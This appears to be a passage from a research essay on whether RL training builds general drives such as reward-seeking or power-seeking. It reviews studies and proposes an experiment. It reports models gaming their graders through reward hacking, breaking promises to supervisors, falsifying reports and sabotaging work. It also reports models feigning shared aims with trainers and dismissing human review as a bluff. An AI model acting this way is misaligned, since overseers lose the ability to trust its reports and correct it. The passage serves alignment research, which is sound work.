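The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen a general motive comes from a study of reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's o3 to test whether later versions were more motivated to do what their grader rewarded. The versions were saved at different stages of a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. Watching them work wouldn't settle the question, because a model motivated to please its grader and one motivated to help its user behave alike whenever the grader rewards helpfulness.

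The researchers therefore changed what the models believed. They wrote thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts about the preferences of graders and of other parties, and trained copies of each version on them. The documents described what each party liked but never how an AI responded, so that the models would have no behaviour to copy.

For example, one copy learned that graders favour list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users favour ordinary loops. A second copy learned the reverse. If the first copy then uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the 40-point difference measures how strongly the model follows graders' preferences over users'.

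The documents have to cover both the user and the grader. In early trials that covered only one, models assumed that other people wanted the same thing, so a model might have adopted the grader's style to please the user. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve them or recognize that it was being tested.

Højmark and colleagues repeated this for three points of programming style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more often against each of the others. Their preferences among the other three parties changed little. The trend was clear on short programming problems but weak or mixed on some longer tasks.

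The researchers then tried the method on honesty. The agent had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, and could then finish its task only by using it. One copy of each version believed that the grader rewarded finishing at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other believed the reverse. The early version broke its promise in 40% of runs when it believed the grader rewarded finishing and in 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. A second test, which tempted the agent to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

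Højmark and colleagues considered whether later versions had absorbed the documents better or thought for longer, and concluded that neither explained the change. They also tested the method on models with known motives. It correctly identified the motives of a model trained to please its grader and another trained to please OpenAI's leadership. It did less well with a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

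This is the closest thing to a demonstration of one motive dominating a language model. By late in training, whether o3 kept a promise depended mostly on what it thought its grader wanted. But the result doesn't establish the claim about convergent drives, for several reasons. The motive was to satisfy the grader, not to acquire resources. Later versions had more training of every kind, so the amount and breadth of reinforcement increased together. Nobody knows how strongly earlier training had reinforced honesty. The evidence also comes from one training run, although Schoen, one of the researchers, says that versions of Claude without added safety training behave similarly.

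The method also can't show whether a model wants its grader's approval for its own sake. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler experiment with the same limitation. Versions of o3 had to output a number according to the user's instructions, while a stray line in the prompt hinted that a different number would earn reward. Later versions followed the hint more often, even when the researchers wrote it in an almost unreadable programming language, but not when they labelled the number a cost instead of a reward.

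When told in the prompt that a human would review any disobedience, the late version sometimes concluded that this was a bluff. It reasoned at such length about the test's real purpose that its motive was impossible to determine. It might have been seeking reward, or something else that a good score would help it get.

### Whether learned cheating spreads

Another group of experiments concerns whether successes in separate tasks build one general disposition, as the argument from breadth requires. Researchers reward a model for exploiting flaws in its scoring (reward hacking) and then see what else changes.

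In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov describe a 2025 experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. The researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks from the company's own systems. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, pretending to share its trainers' aims, sabotaging work and cooperating with people who had malicious goals. This wider misbehavior stopped when the researchers prevented the cheating, used varied safety training, or told the model during training that cheating was acceptable.

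In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open models. The models reliably learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour appeared in only some models and runs, and was rare even in those.

Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on more varied programming tasks and gave them no documents about cheating. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and both models also cheated on tasks unlike those in training. But neither showed any new sign of sabotage, deception or ill will. The researchers also told one model during training that cheating would be terrible, hoping it would come to see itself as wicked, but this made no difference.

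The models exploited tasks that resembled their training but often missed easy opportunities elsewhere. If they had acquired one strong desire for reward, they should have cheated wherever reward was available. In a maze task, for instance, a model could have searched the computer's files, found the scoring program and seen how to fool it. The model seldom looked, but when it did, it cheated successfully. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a large set of tricks and "some light drive" to use them.

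This looks more like a collection of separate habits than one shared drive. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* also reports that models trained in four settings with loopholes learned exploits that carried over in limited ways. Some exploits, though, lasted longer when the model learned them from reward than when it copied them from examples.

Højmark and colleagues reached a somewhat different conclusion about two reward-hacking models that Redwood Research had trained from the same starting models. On short programming tasks, training in reward hacking raised GPT-OSS's average tendency to side with its grader from 33 points to 86, and Kimi's from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned the tricks the models had learned, so the models must have acquired some general interest in what graders want. Both findings could be true, because a model may care about its grader when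 it is writing a program and knows what the grader likes, but make little effort to find out what the grader likes in an unfamiliar setting.

Yudelson and Ivanov warn that their training may have been too short or too narrow to produce a more general motive. Nearly all their tasks involved software, and they may have been far less diverse than the critical level in *Physics of RL*'s toy model.

### Why none of this tests domination

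The claim that a convergent drive will dominate is about an agent that has to choose between two learned values, one rewarded in many contexts and the other in few. Testing it requires knowing how training reinforced each value. Most studies of power-seeking use finished models, whose makers have not published how many training tasks rewarded money, access or survival. A low rate of power-seeking might mean that breadth of reinforcement doesn't matter, or only that these models never had a broadly reinforced desire for power.

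The opposition to power in these tests also usually comes from an instruction. Models learn to follow instructions in nearly every task, so a model that obeys an order to shut down has put one broad disposition above another. None of the studies lets an agent revise its values and then tests it again. The agent with the keys and chests did pursue something useless, but keys had helped it in only one kind of task.

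Even the more basic claims about shards have little evidence behind them. In a later forum discussion, Turner said the theoretical writing had stopped partly because of burnout and partly because more theory seemed less important when Turner "hadn't even empirically confirmed some of my basic suspicions" about whether real systems develop several shards for different situations. Turner says a study of a maze-solving network later supplied such evidence, but that study does not show how a language model would resolve a conflict between two values.

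### An experiment that could test it

After Google DeepMind's study, a commenter suggested testing how models respond to shutdown when it conflicts with a drive that training has created, instead of with an instruction. The same idea could work for resources. Suppose researchers train language models as office agents on sixteen kinds of task, such as booking freight, checking invoices and planning rotas. Each agent does every kind of task 1,600 times, and sometimes it can claim extra processors, which help it finish.

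The groups differ in where the processors are available. In one group, the agent can claim them on 1,600 occasions, all in freight tasks. In a second, the 1,600 occasions are divided equally among four kinds of task, and in a third, among all sixteen, with 100 in each. All the agents do the same mixture of work, so any difference between them should come from the variety of contexts in which processors are useful.

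Holding the total fixed also separates the effect of variety from the effect of amount. In the earlier illustration with twenty contexts, the drive was strong because every context added more reinforcement to a single total. If breadth strengthens a drive only in this way, these three groups should have equally strong drives. The researchers therefore need two more groups. In one, processors would be available on only 100 occasions, all in one kind of task. In the other, they would be available on 100 occasions in each of four kinds. Comparing all five groups would show whether a drive grows because it is rewarded in more kinds of task or only because it is rewarded more in total.

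Every agent also works at a clinic, where no extra processors are available. There, it earns reward on 400 occasions for acting on the competing narrow value, which is keeping patients' names out of the files it sends.

The researchers then switch off learning and test the agent at the clinic. It can now get extra processors, but only by sending the computing department a file that contains patients' names. In some tests, the processors would help. In others, the agent has already finished and the processors will vanish before its next task. In the most demanding tests, the agent also loses points for claiming them. The researchers record how often the agent sends the names. They also measure k, the strength of its desire for processors in themselves, as the number of points it would give up for useless processors when no names are involved.

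A few variations would show what kind of disposition the agent has learned. If it wants resources in general, it should also claim useless storage space or money, which it has never needed. If it has only a habit, it will ignore processors that it must obtain in an unfamiliar way. In some tests, the researchers should also refer to the clinic's file by number, so that no name appears while the agent plans.

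In the final stage, each agent reviews a record of its choices and writes rules for its future work. Researchers then train a copy of the agent to follow those rules, and test it again. Some agents should write their rules in the abstract, and others after working through particular cases, including some at the clinic. If Turner is right that only active values affect how conflicts are settled, the agents that work through cases should end up giving privacy more weight than the others do. A comparison group should write rules about something unrelated, such as email layout, and get the same amount of further training.

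The rival positions predict different results:

| Position | Before reflection | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Widely useful drives win out | Agents send names even for useless processors, and do so more often if processors helped in more kinds of task | The drive survives, and the rules make exceptions to privacy |
| Context-bound values hold drives in check | Agents protect names they can see, however many kinds of task rewarded claiming processors | The rules extend privacy to files that the agent knows only by number |
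| Power is only a means | Agents may send names for useful processors, but not for useless ones | Little changes, because there is no extra desire to remove |
| Reward-seeking is the stronger rival | Agents do whatever they believe the grader rewards | The rules follow the grader's supposed preferences |

People who expect reflection to demote a drive predict that k will fall toward zero in the final tests. Those who expect the drive to become entrenched predict that it will stay high, especially in agents that wrote their rules in the abstract.

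The researchers could test for reward-seeking with Højmark and colleagues' method. They would teach one copy of the agent that graders reward it for claiming processors but users dislike it when it does, and teach another copy the reverse. If the choice at the clinic changes with these beliefs, the agent may be pursuing processors only to raise its score.

### What could mislead the researchers

Two agents rewarded on the same number of occasions may not be reinforced equally, because success teaches an agent little once it has become routine. Success will probably become routine sooner for an agent that meets all 1,600 occasions in freight tasks than for one that meets them in sixteen kinds of task. The researchers should add up the advantage from each occasion for each agent and adjust the training until the two totals match.

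Other traits might also spread along with the drive, as an unrewarded trait did in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. An agent trained to claim processors may also become more persistent, and persistence could lead it to send the patients' file. One remedy is to train another group of agents on a habit unrelated to resources, such as checking every total twice, and reward that habit just as widely. If those agents break confidentiality as readily to check a useless total, then the breadth of the reward matters, but power has no special influence.

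Language models also bring values from their original training text, which includes stories of greedy administrators and careful nurses, so they may favour money or privacy before the experiment starts. Researchers can measure both preferences beforehand, and can run some groups with an invented resource that has no reputation. The rules an agent writes for itself present a similar problem. A model may write what a decent assistant would be expected to write and go on behaving as before, so only the repeated tests should count as evidence.

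An agent might take useless processors only because it doubts that they are useless. Varying the odds, as in the earlier test, should reveal some of that doubt. An agent that recognizes the whole situation as a test would be harder to deal with. During the shutdown experiment, Gemini sometimes suspected that it was being tested.

The strength of the narrow value also matters. A drive might outweigh privacy after 400 rewarded occasions but not after 1,600, or not after one severe penalty. With three levels of training in privacy, five groups and six runs of each combination, the experiment would need 90 agents, fewer than the 108 that Brown and Young trained for their mazes. Small language models would cost less, but they may be too simple to examine their own values meaningfully. Researchers could run the full design on small models, then repeat the groups with the widest and narrowest training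 on a larger model, where the reflection stage would be more informative.
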